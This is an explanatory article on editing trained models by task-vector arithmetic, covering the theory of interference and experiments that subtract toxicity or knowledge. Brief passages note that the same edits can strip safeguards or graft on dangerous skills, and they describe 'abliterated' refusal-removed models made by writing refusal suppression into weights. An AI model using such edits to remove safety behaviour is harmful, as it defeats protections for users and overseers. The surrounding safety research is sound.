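# Adding and removing capabilities in trained AI models by weight arithmetic: safety and ethics

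## What weight arithmetic is and how an edit is made

Weight arithmetic changes a trained AI model by adding numbers to its weights or subtracting them. The numbers come from comparing two versions of the same model, one before and one after some extra training. The edit itself involves no training. Anyone who has the files can make it with a few arithmetic operations per weight, and the edited model is as large and as fast as the original. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the method its usual form and name, task arithmetic, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022).

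A model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of calculations that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets and that determine its behaviour. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the size of a saved copy at 350 gigabytes. Training repeatedly measures the model's error on examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

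Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model is trained on a very large and general body of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical questions or pictures of traffic signs, and usually changes the weights only a little. Because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the pre-trained one, every weight in one model has a counterpart in the other, so it makes sense to subtract one set of weights from the other.

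### The task vector and the four operations

Write θ (theta) for the full list of a model's weights. The task vector τ (tau) is the list after fine-tuning minus the list before:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

An edit adds some multiple of that vector to a model:

θ_new = θ + λτ

The scaling coefficient λ (lambda) is a number that sets how strong the edit is. Setting λ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model if θ is the pre-trained model. The other values are the useful ones, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, group their uses into four operations.

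The simplest edit is scaling. A λ between 0 and 1 is meant to weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught, and a λ above 1 is meant to strengthen it.

Addition combines several task vectors with the pretrained weights, θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …, to give one model several skills. Merging means combining the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model, and adding their task vectors is one way to do it.

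Negation uses a negative λ. To make a model do less of something, an editor first trains a copy to do more of it, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. If the pre-trained and fine-tuned models are two points on a straight line, negation starts at the pre-trained point and moves away from the fine-tuned one. No training run produced the weights at the new point, so the only way to learn how the edited model behaves is to test it.

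Analogy applies when A is to B as C is to D, and the editor has vectors for A, B and C but not D. The editor estimates D as C + (B − A). Ilharco and colleagues used this method to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews. They took a vector from labelled Amazon reviews (C), added one from unlabelled Yelp text (B) and subtracted one from unlabelled Amazon text (A), so that B − A represented the difference between the two sites. With a small version of the text model T5, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp data. With a large version, it rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%.

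A toy model with four weights illustrates how an edit is made. Suppose one copy is fine-tuned on rude comments and another on arithmetic problems, and the editor wants a model that is less rude and better at arithmetic.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on rude comments | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
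| Rudeness vector | +0.20 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic vector | 0 | +0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Edited model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The last row subtracts half of the rudeness vector (λ = −0.5) and adds the whole arithmetic vector (λ = 1). Weights 1 and 2 are each changed by only one of these edits, but weight 3 is changed by both. It starts at 0.80, gains 0.15 from the subtraction and loses 0.10 from the addition, ending at 0.85. Its value in the arithmetic model was 0.70, so removing rudeness has moved it away from that value. If the weight matters for arithmetic, the skill may suffer. This is called interference, which is a change that one task vector causes in behaviour that came from another vector or the original model.

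The sums in the table give the edited weights exactly, but the resulting change in behaviour can't be calculated the same way. A network's output is not proportional to its weights, so adding half a vector may not produce half the effect, and it is not obvious that adding vectors should work at all. Theory partly explains why it does.

### How an editor chooses λ

Too small a λ hardly changes the behaviour, while too large a λ makes the model start to fail at everything. No formula gives the right value in advance, so researchers usually try a range of values and score each edited model on held-out data (examples not used in the fine-tuning).

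For removal, the editor needs two such sets, one to measure the target and one to detect damage to a control task, which the edit should leave alone. When Ilharco and colleagues removed skills from image classifiers, they tried 21 strengths from 0 to 1 and kept the largest at which the model still had 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For GPT-2, they kept the largest strength that raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts real text, by no more than half a point.

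If an editor picks λ so that the control score falls by at most 5%, the reported drop will be at most 5% by design. The experiment measures how far the target behaviour falls within that limit, but not how the edit affects abilities that the control task doesn't test.

For addition, Ilharco and colleagues found that λ values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, though the best value varied a lot from case to case. They used a single λ for the whole sum of vectors. A separate λ for each vector might do better, but trying 21 values for each of eight vectors would mean testing about 38 billion combinations.

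A poor choice of λ can lower a merged model's scores, but the size of the effect depends on the model. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) compared the recommended default of 0.4 with a λ tuned on held-out data. For one text model, the average score was 73.2% both ways. For a small image model, it was 60.4% with the default and 70.1% with tuning, while plain averaging of the weights scored 65.8%. So the edit needs no training, but it does need test data and someone to decide what the tests should cover.

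### Why the models must share a starting point

Adding a task vector from one model to another requires both models to have the same architecture (the same layers, of the same sizes). Otherwise the task vector and the other model's weights are lists of different lengths, and their entries can't be paired and added.

Weight arithmetic needs models with a common starting point because the units inside a layer have no natural order. If two units swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, although its list of weights changes. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orderings, and every additional layer multiplies the count. Two networks trained separately will almost certainly have different orderings. If weights 1 and 3 exchanged roles in a copy of the toy model, the rudeness vector would push both of them in the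 wrong direction. Fine-tuning from a common pre-trained model avoids this problem because, as Song and Zheng explain, each unit keeps the role it had after pre-training.

Two papers measured what happens when an editor ignores this. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) added task vectors from one image model to another with the same architecture but different pre-training data. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose by 0.28 percentage points, compared with 32 points for ordinary fine-tuning. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, and accuracy fell by 7.95 points. λ probably explains the difference. Rinaldi and colleagues searched for the best value, which can shrink a useless vector until it does no harm, whereas Son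 and colleagues added theirs at full strength.

Both papers then show a way around the need for a shared starting point. The editor runs the same small set of examples through both models, finds the rotation that best maps one model's internal signals onto the other's, and applies that rotation to the task vector before adding it. With five examples per class, Son and colleagues gained 17.8 of the 30.7 points that fine-tuning would have given. Versions of the method also work between models of different sizes. When Son and colleagues moved vectors to a wider image model, using 100 examples per task, they gained 18.9 of a possible 35.2 points. The experiments cover image recognition and a handful of text tasks, so they don't establish whether safety behaviour would transfer in the same way. A shared starting point still looks strongly preferable in practice, but no longer strictly necessary.

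Anyone can download and edit the weights of an open-weight model, and many other models are derived from popular ones. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that came from a single pre-trained model, BERT-base. Any two models from such a family, including the original, are candidates for arithmetic if they have the same architecture.

### LoRA, TIES and DARE

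Much fine-tuning today produces something close to a ready-made task vector. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small add-on for some of the network's weight matrices. The add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and has the same shape as the original matrix W₀, so the adapted matrix is W₀ + BA. A typical matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they contain fewer than 100,000 numbers in total. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

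The product BA is the task vector for that matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that a user can subtract it to recover the original weights and then add a different task vector. Combining two LoRAs requires adding their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Summing the Bs and the As separately before multiplying introduces cross terms that belong to neither task.

Two merging methods, TIES and DARE, are common in the experiments. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, determines whether their combined push on each weight is up or down, and averages the entries that push in that direction. In the toy model, it would keep the push on weight 3 from the removal of rudeness and discard the opposing push from arithmetic. DARE deletes a random share of each task vector's entries and scales up the rest to compensate. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, reports that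 a model's internal representations stay almost the same, with similarities above 0.95, when 90% of the changes from fine-tuning are deleted, which suggests that many of these changes are redundant.

### Neighbouring techniques

Several other methods also change a model after training, and people often discuss them together with weight arithmetic.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate results it produces as it processes an input, without changing its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering in three steps: pick a concept, compute the direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and add that direction at chosen layers while the model generates its answer. The operator can turn steering off between questions, whereas a weight edit is saved in the model file and is present in every copy of it. Some researchers also use "task vector"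 for a direction in the activations, as *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) notes, but in what follows the term always means a difference between weights.

Weight changes and activation steering can be translated into each other, at least approximately. *First-Order Steering* (2026) gives a way to turn weight changes into approximate steering vectors. In the other direction, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that a steering change that suppresses refusal at run time can be made permanent in the weights. This can produce a refusal-removed model, which is a published model whose weights somebody has edited so that it no longer declines requests. Makers of these models often call them "abliterated". The result is an ordinary model file. The method is related to task arithmetic but is not an instance of it, because it does not subtract one fine-tuned model from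 another. It still raises much the same questions about side effects and responsibility, and people outside laboratories download and use these models.

Fact editing is meant to change one item of knowledge, such as who holds an office, without changing the rest. A task vector is broader, because it contains everything the model learned from a dataset, including things the editor never noticed, such as tone, format and habits of phrasing.

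Unlearning by further training is another way to pursue the goal of negation. A common version, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on the unwanted material. When Ilharco and colleagues compared it with negation, it badly reduced performance on the control tasks as well as the target. They also combined gradient ascent with weight arithmetic in image classifiers, moving the weights only part of the way from the pre-trained model to the one gradient ascent had produced. For the same amount of forgetting, this hybrid kept more control accuracy than negation did.

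### Two hopes and three questions

People who care about safety hope to use weight arithmetic in two ways. One is removal, which subtracts toxicity or dangerous knowledge from a model. The other is grafting, which takes a skill or safeguard that someone has already trained and adds it to a model that lacks it. Both are attractive because they take little compute, but someone who wants to subtract a safeguard or graft on a dangerous skill can do so just as easily.

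Whether either hope is justified depends on whether the target changed, whether anything else changed, and whether the change will last. Each question needs a different kind of evidence. A test before and after the edit can show whether the target changed, provided it measures the behaviour itself and not a convenient stand-in. Any change the edit was not meant to make is an off-target effect, and a control task detects only the effects that somebody thought to look for. Whether the change will last is uncertain even when a model fails every question about a subject, because it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. One way to find out is a relearning test, which trains the edited model again briefly and measures how quickly the ability comes back.

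## Theory: when an edit changes only its target

An ideal edit would change only the target behaviour. To study when this can happen, researchers approximate the model's output near its original weights, using a standard method called a Taylor expansion. The approximation has a straight-line part and a correction for how the output curves as the weights change.

### The output near the original weights

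Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on an input x, treated as a single number, such as the score for one possible answer. The gradient g records how quickly that number changes as each weight changes. The Hessian H is a square table with one row and one column per weight. It records curvature: each entry gives the amount by which a change in one weight alters the effect of changing another. If an editor adds two task vectors with strengths λ₁ and λ₂, the output is approximately

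f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + λ₁gᵀτ₁ + λ₂gᵀτ₂ + ½λ₁²τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½λ₂²τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + λ₁λ₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂

The two terms containing g are the first-order effects, and the two terms with ½ come from the curvature along each vector. Each of these four terms depends on only one vector, so it is the same whether or not the other vector is present. The last term, called the cross term, is the interference between the two vectors, and it can't be found by testing the two edits separately.

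A network with two weights shows where the cross term comes from. Suppose a signal passes through the first weight and then the second, so the output is their product, and both weights start at 1. The first task vector adds 0.5 to the first weight, and the second task vector adds 0.5 to the second weight. Either one alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, so adding the two effects predicts an output of 2. Applying both gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the extra 0.25 is the cross term. In a real network, such products occur throughout because every layer feeds the next.

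Small edits interfere less because the cross term is proportional to λ₁λ₂, while each vector's first-order effect is proportional to its own λ. If both λs fall to 0.2, each vector alone changes the output by 0.1, but the cross term is 0.01.

The expansion also helps explain why adding task vectors works. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that after a single training step on a task's full dataset, the task vector is the negative gradient of that task's error multiplied by the step size. Adding the vectors of several tasks therefore gives the same result as one step of joint training on all of them. With more steps, the two results diverge, mainly because of curvature.

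Subtracting a vector does not produce the exact opposite of adding it. A negative λ reverses the first-order effect but not the vector's own curvature term, which scales with λ². First-order effects can still be harmful even though they add up. If gᵀτ is far from zero on another task's inputs, the vector by itself changes the answers there. When an editor subtracts one vector from the original model, there is no cross term, so every side effect comes from that vector alone.

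### Orthogonal vectors can still interfere

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Cosine similarity rescales this sum to between −1 and 1. Ilharco and colleagues observed that vectors from different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, but this alone doesn't show that they won't interfere.

The two-weight network is a counterexample because its task vectors, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), are orthogonal but still interfere. Adding the first vector twice takes the output from 1 to 1.5 to 2 with no interference, even though a vector and its copy have a cosine similarity of 1. The cross term depends on τ₁ᵀHτ₂, which reduces to the ordinary test for orthogonality only when H is a multiple of the identity matrix. In that case, the output curves equally in every direction and no weight changes another's effect on the output.

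Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, makes the same argument about a task's error. When an editor adds a vector for task 2 to a model that already has a low error on task 1, the damage to task 1 depends on how steeply its error rises in the direction of the new vector. The new vector can therefore do a lot of damage even at right angles to task 1's vector, and can be safe even when parallel to it. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure of angle that depends on the task's data, under which ordinary orthogonality is the right criterion only in a special case.

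This settles the theoretical point, but it has not yet helped people who edit models predict the damage more accurately. Moayedikia tested a curvature-based measure on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that it predicted the damage from merging no better than the plain length of the weight changes.

Another reason a low cosine similarity is weak evidence is that very long lists of numbers are nearly orthogonal by default. Two random lists of a billion entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003 in magnitude. The measure can also miss an overlap. If two edits to a weight matrix act on the same input feature but produce outputs in orthogonal directions, their similarity is zero. Overlap of this sort seems to be common. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one encoder on eight unrelated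 datasets moved the same features each time, along directions that the other tasks also used. *Model Merging* (2026) proposes a score for such overlap that an editor can compute from the task vectors alone, which takes little compute but leaves out H.

Some direct measurements of curvature are more encouraging. *MergeMix* (2026) compared four domains of training data and found that each domain's error curved less along the other domains' gradients than along its own. The task vectors were also nearly orthogonal. So interference is often modest, but near-orthogonality doesn't guarantee that it will be. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) merged two safety-trained models whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, and the merged model still lost most of one of the two skills.

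### How much interference language models show

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured something close to the cross term in language models of up to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of a model on tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and giving safe responses, then combined the vectors in pairs at 36 settings of the two strengths. For each setting, they predicted the merged model's next-word scores by adding the changes that each vector caused on its own. They then measured the gap between the predicted and actual scores, as a share of how far the actual scores had moved from the original model's. The prediction already includes each vector's own curvature, so the gap consists of the cross term and smaller terms of higher order.

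In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the departure was about 0.4% when one of the vectors was a random direction and 2.5% for the code and maths vectors. It was 8.5% for the code and safety vectors, nearly as much as the 9.3% for two vectors trained on the same task. Cosine similarity and other summaries of the weights did not predict how much new pairs of vectors would interfere.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the prompt format. On 60 code prompts in plain form, interference was 6.9 percentage points higher for code and safety than for code and maths. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into their fine-tuning template, the gap fell to 0.3 points. In a chat template not used in fine-tuning, it was 12.5 points. An editor who tests a merged model only in its training format could therefore miss the extra interference.

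Not every failed merge should be blamed on the cross term, though. A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), found that this kind of measurement does not track which merges collapse. According to Zhu and colleagues, the study traced the damage to what each vector does by itself. If that is right, testing each edit alone on the other task's inputs would reveal much of the damage before merging. Neither result is much evidence about removal, because the measured strengths ran from 0.2 to 1.2, with no subtraction.

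### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a name and a formal definition to the condition that an ideal edit would meet. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs D_t, and no input belongs to two tasks. A model has weight disentanglement if, for the strengths in question,

f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_pre + λ_tτ_t) when x is in D_t

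f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_pre) when x is in none of the sets

Under this definition, each vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs, and all other inputs get the original model's output. The changes need not be improvements, so a disentangled model may still perform poorly. The definition also assumes that inputs can be separated by task, which is reasonable for photographs of cars and pictures of digits but less reasonable for a language model, where a single question about chemistry may draw on both a useful skill and a dangerous one.

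According to an older explanation, fine-tuning moves the weights so little that only the first-order terms matter. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. They added eight task vectors to a small CLIP model and got an average accuracy of 71.4%. When they kept only the first-order part of the model's response to the same vectors, accuracy was 57.1%. The higher-order terms therefore improved accuracy, so the older explanation was incomplete.

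They defined a disentanglement error to measure how far a real model is from the ideal for a pair of tasks. The error for task 1 is the share of its inputs for which the model with τ₁ alone and the model with both vectors predict different classes. Task 2's error uses τ₂ alone instead, and the total is the sum of the two, so it runs from 0 to 2.

In CLIP, this error was small only near the original weights, and it rose when both λs went above 1. One reason is that the cross term grows. Another is that when both λs are 0, all the models being compared are identical, so the error is trivially zero. The error is also measured only on inputs from the two tasks, so a low error can't show that the rest of the model is intact, which is what someone removing a dangerous skill most needs to know.

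Disentanglement appears to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models that started from random weights. The smallest of these models averaged 48.5% on the eight tasks when fine-tuned on each one separately, but adding the vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 5.3%.

They also found that better disentanglement makes removal more selective. They fine-tuned the model's first-order approximation, called the linearised model, and subtracted the resulting vectors. The original small CLIP model averaged 48.4% accuracy on the target tasks. Ordinary negation cut this to 24.0%, and the linearised version cut it to 10.9%. Accuracy on the control task was about 61% in both cases. However, linearised fine-tuning can double the memory needed and take two to three times as long.

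### Training vectors that interfere less

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, asked what would make a model disentangled in the first place. If only first-order effects count, the condition for two tasks t and j becomes very simple:

τ_jᵀg(x) = 0 for every input x of task t

Here g(x) is the gradient for input x. The vector for task j must have no first-order effect on task t's inputs, so the condition depends on the vector and the data together, not on the angle between two vectors.

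Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the two tasks rely on separate internal features, which they call task-feature specialisation. Fine-tuning on task j barely changes the weights of features that task j doesn't use, and the features task j does use don't affect task t's outputs, so no feature contributes to the interference. The argument fails if the tasks share any feature, and they accept that complete separation is rare in practice.

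As evidence that pre-trained models come close, they report that the angles between columns of a CLIP model's weight matrices are sharply concentrated around 90°, as their theory predicts. But random columns with hundreds of entries would also be nearly perpendicular, so this is weak evidence.

OrthoReg is a penalty applied during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles with one another and towards a fixed length. On the smallest CLIP model, negating the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning left 25.05% accuracy on the target tasks, and OrthoReg lowered this to 18.55% with no loss on the control task. The gains on two larger models were under 2 points. Linearised fine-tuning left even lower accuracy, between 8% and 12%, and adding OrthoReg to it changed little in most cases.

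The proof that OrthoReg reduces interference rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the gradient on task t's inputs points roughly along task t's own vector, which lets the angle between two task vectors stand in for the condition above. It also drops every term containing H, although the earlier CLIP experiments had shown that those terms matter. The experiments are therefore better evidence for OrthoReg than the proof is. Liu and colleagues note that the error bounds in *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025), like their own proof, explicitly require near-orthogonality. An editor has to apply OrthoReg or linearisation while training the task vector, so neither helps someone who has only a finished fine-tuned model.

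### When two tasks share a basis

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from how the tasks relate to each other, whereas the results so far concern how vectors and features are arranged inside the model. It analyses the full model rather than a linearised one.

In their setting an input is a string of tokens, and each task has a pattern to look for. Some tokens carry the pattern and some carry its opposite, and the correct label depends on which is more common. The number α (alpha) measures how similar the two tasks' patterns are. It is 0 for irrelevant tasks, positive for aligned tasks, where learning one helps with the other, and negative for contradictory tasks, where learning one hurts the other. The edited model always contains the whole of the first task's vector plus λ times the second's:

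θ_new = θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂

The theorems give values of λ that guarantee a result. In the table, β is a small error term that depends on the training settings, and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

| Relation between the tasks | λ that makes the model good at both | λ that keeps task 1 and leaves the model bad at task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (α = 0) | 1 + β or more | 0 or less |
| Aligned (α > 0) | 1 − α + β or more | 0 to c/2, if α is below 1 − c |
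| Contradictory (α < 0) | None given | From the order of −1/α² up to about 0 |

The paper gives the upper limit for contradictory tasks in slightly different forms, and in the theorem itself it is just below zero. Even with irrelevant tasks, an editor can't subtract without limit, because the guaranteed error on task 1 grows by as much as β times the absolute value of λ.

For aligned tasks, the range in the last column contains no negative numbers. The guaranteed way to keep the model bad at task 2 is to leave out that task's vector or add very little of it, and this works only if the tasks aren't too closely aligned.

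These are sufficient conditions, so a λ outside the range may still work. The proofs cover a transformer with one layer and one attention head, on tasks with two possible labels and one pattern each. Large language models have dozens of layers and handle far messier tasks, so the theorems can guide expectations about them but don't guarantee the same results.

Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a pre-trained image model with coloured handwritten digits. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, and the colours determined how the tasks were related. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In the second, the share of odd digits that were red was 50% (irrelevant), 90% (aligned) or 5% (contradictory), and the same share of even digits were green. They tried λ from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and kept the value with the largest gap between the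 two scores.

| Second task | Best λ for removal | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Score on task 2 from colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% | 50% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.20% | 90.51% | 90% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% | 5% |

The last column, calculated from the colour shares, is the score of a model that ignores the digit's shape and labels every red digit odd and every green digit even. This rule would score 95% on task 1. The edited models score within about half a point of the last column each time, so they appear to have relied almost entirely on the colour rule from task 1.

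This explains the aligned case. The best λ was 0, so subtracting any amount of the second vector did no better than leaving it out. The model still scored 90.51% on task 2 because the rule it had learned from task 1 also works there.

The 4.97% score in the contradictory case shows that the model still had information about the task, even though it looks like the most thorough removal. With two possible answers, a model that knew nothing about the task would score about 50%, whereas reversing this model's answers gives a score of about 95%. Red mostly meant odd in the first task and even in the second, so the model was consistently applying the opposite rule. Likewise, on a test of dangerous knowledge with two options per question, a score far below 50% is a sign that the model still has the information.

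The digit experiment has another weakness as evidence about removal, because the model never fully had the second skill before the edit. For irrelevant and contradictory tasks, Li and colleagues report success at any λ of 0 or below, so leaving the vector out (λ = 0) was enough. Their experiment with books is closer to real removal. They trained Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector trained on the first Harry Potter novel alone. They measured how much of each book's wording the model could still reproduce.

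At λ = −1, the score for the target book fell by 37%. Scores also fell for two books that the edit was not meant to remove, by 35% for the second Harry Potter novel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. As the theory predicts, the damage was greater for the book more closely aligned with the target. A low-rank (LoRA) vector was somewhat more selective, with falls of 36%, 24% and 14%.

Dangerous skills are often more like the second novel than like an unrelated task. Finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to fix it, and making a toxic compound draws on ordinary chemistry. Subtraction is least selective for aligned tasks like these. An editor who subtracts enough to remove the harmful skill should expect to lose some of the useful one, and may have to leave much of the harmful skill in place to protect the useful one.

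An editor can get some warning of this before making the edit. Li and colleagues estimate alignment by running two fine-tuned models, one per task, on both tasks' test inputs and comparing their outputs. The result was 0.50 for the two Harry Potter novels and 0.24 for the first Harry Potter novel paired with *Pride and Prejudice*. The estimate doesn't require a merged model, but it does require a fine-tuned model and test data for each skill the editor wants to protect.

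## Experiments that remove a behaviour

A removal experiment tests a model on the target behaviour and on control tasks, before and after an edit. In the first such experiments with task vectors, Ilharco and colleagues also tried several other edits, and those comparisons help in interpreting later results.

### Toxic text and image recognition

For their subtraction of toxicity from GPT-2, Ilharco and colleagues trained the vector on online comments that scored above 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity. They had each version of the model write 1,000 texts and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial", to provoke the behaviour. The control task was predicting Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity is better. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

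| Edit | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxicity vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Adding a random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | Above 10 billion |

After gradient ascent, the model produces no toxic comments, the best result in the table, because it no longer produces language. It predicts ordinary text far worse than a model that guessed every token at random, which would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The toxicity classifier is also of little use on such output. It labelled none of the texts toxic, yet their average toxicity score was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the original model. A low score on the target behaviour therefore means little until a control task shows that the model still works.

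The random vector tests whether any change of this size would disturb a behaviour as rare as toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues gave it the same length as the toxicity vector in every layer, and it changed neither score, so the effect must come from the toxicity vector's direction. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the obvious alternative to subtraction, did worse on both measures.

The benefit was smaller in smaller models. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. With 1,000 texts per model, the difference for GPT-2 Small is only 12 texts, which could be due to chance. On separate prompts chosen to be especially provocative, subtraction reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large, but a good deal remained.

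The image experiments followed the same plan with eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and handwritten digits. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the largest image model tested, subtracting task vectors cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%, partly because the rule for choosing λ allowed a loss of up to 5%. Subtracting random vectors also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but reduced target accuracy only to 60.9%.

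On one of the tasks in the average, recognising handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. A score this far below chance means that the model still distinguishes the digits, as with the reversed colour rule in the digit experiment of Li and colleagues. Choosing the largest λ that the control task allows makes this kind of overshoot more likely.

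Negation also worked best where fine-tuning had improved the model most. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning adds little, the vector gives a less clear direction to move away from. In their example, fine-tuning only slightly improved recognition of celebrities' faces, and negation weakened that ability less than it weakened reading text in images. This is a problem for safety because the model often already has the abilities most worth removing, so fine-tuning may add little.

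The experiments show that weight subtraction can reduce a behaviour on the prompts tested, with a modest drop in performance on one control task. This design can't show how the model would respond to other prompts, whether it kept abilities outside the control task, or whether anyone could restore the behaviour.

### Splitting a vector into shared and unique parts

Plain subtraction had problems on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model about nine times the size of GPT-2 Large. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) built toxic vectors from two datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-written hate speech, some of it subtle, and RealToxicityPrompts contains openings of web texts that can lead a model to continue with toxic text. The four control tasks covered school mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and questions in several languages.

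Subtracting the whole vector cut the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts by two thirds, from 51.4 to 17.3, but on ToxiGen only from 79.1 to 73.1. The average score on the control tasks fell from 35.9 to 31.5. Scores fell on most of these tasks, with the largest drop in reasoning (39.0 to 30.1). School mathematics barely changed (14.6 to 14.7), so using it as the only control task would have missed the damage.

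Damirchi and colleagues blame the contents of the vector. A model fine-tuned on toxic sentences also learns things that it would learn from many other texts, and subtracting the vector takes those away too. Their remedy is to find the part of the toxic vector that overlaps with other task vectors, and to leave that part alone. They do this separately for each layer, where the task vector is a matrix W of weight changes:

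1. They use a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to find the directions in which W can push the layer's output. These directions form the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ then keeps whatever part of a signal lies along those directions and deletes the rest.
2. They compute P₁ for the toxic vector and P₂ for another task vector, and multiply them. A direction that both vectors use passes through P₁P₂ unchanged, so its eigenvalue (the factor by which the matrix stretches it) is 1. If only one vector uses a direction, its eigenvalue is 0.
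3. Real vectors never line up perfectly, so they count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85. This allows an angle of up to about 23 degrees between the two vectors' directions.
4. They project W onto the shared directions to get its shared part, W_shared. The unique part is what remains, W_unique = W − W_shared, and they subtract only that from the model.

Suppose a layer has three outputs. The toxic vector changes outputs 1 and 2, and a vector from a physics course changes outputs 2 and 3. Both vectors change output 2, so the edit subtracts only the toxic vector's changes to output 1.

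The method depends on each vector using only some of the available directions. If two vectors each used all of them, both P matrices would leave every signal unchanged, and the method would count everything as shared and subtract nothing. The method also compares vectors only by their effect on a layer's outputs, so two vectors that change the same output in response to quite different inputs count as overlapping, even if the behaviours have nothing else in common.

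For the toxicity test, Damirchi and colleagues repeated the procedure with a pool of other LLaMA-2-7B models that people had fine-tuned on subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire. They give the pool's size as seven in the main text but list ten models in the appendix. The table also includes Model Surgery, a rival method that trains simple classifiers on a model's activations to locate the weights behind a behaviour.

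| LLaMA-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

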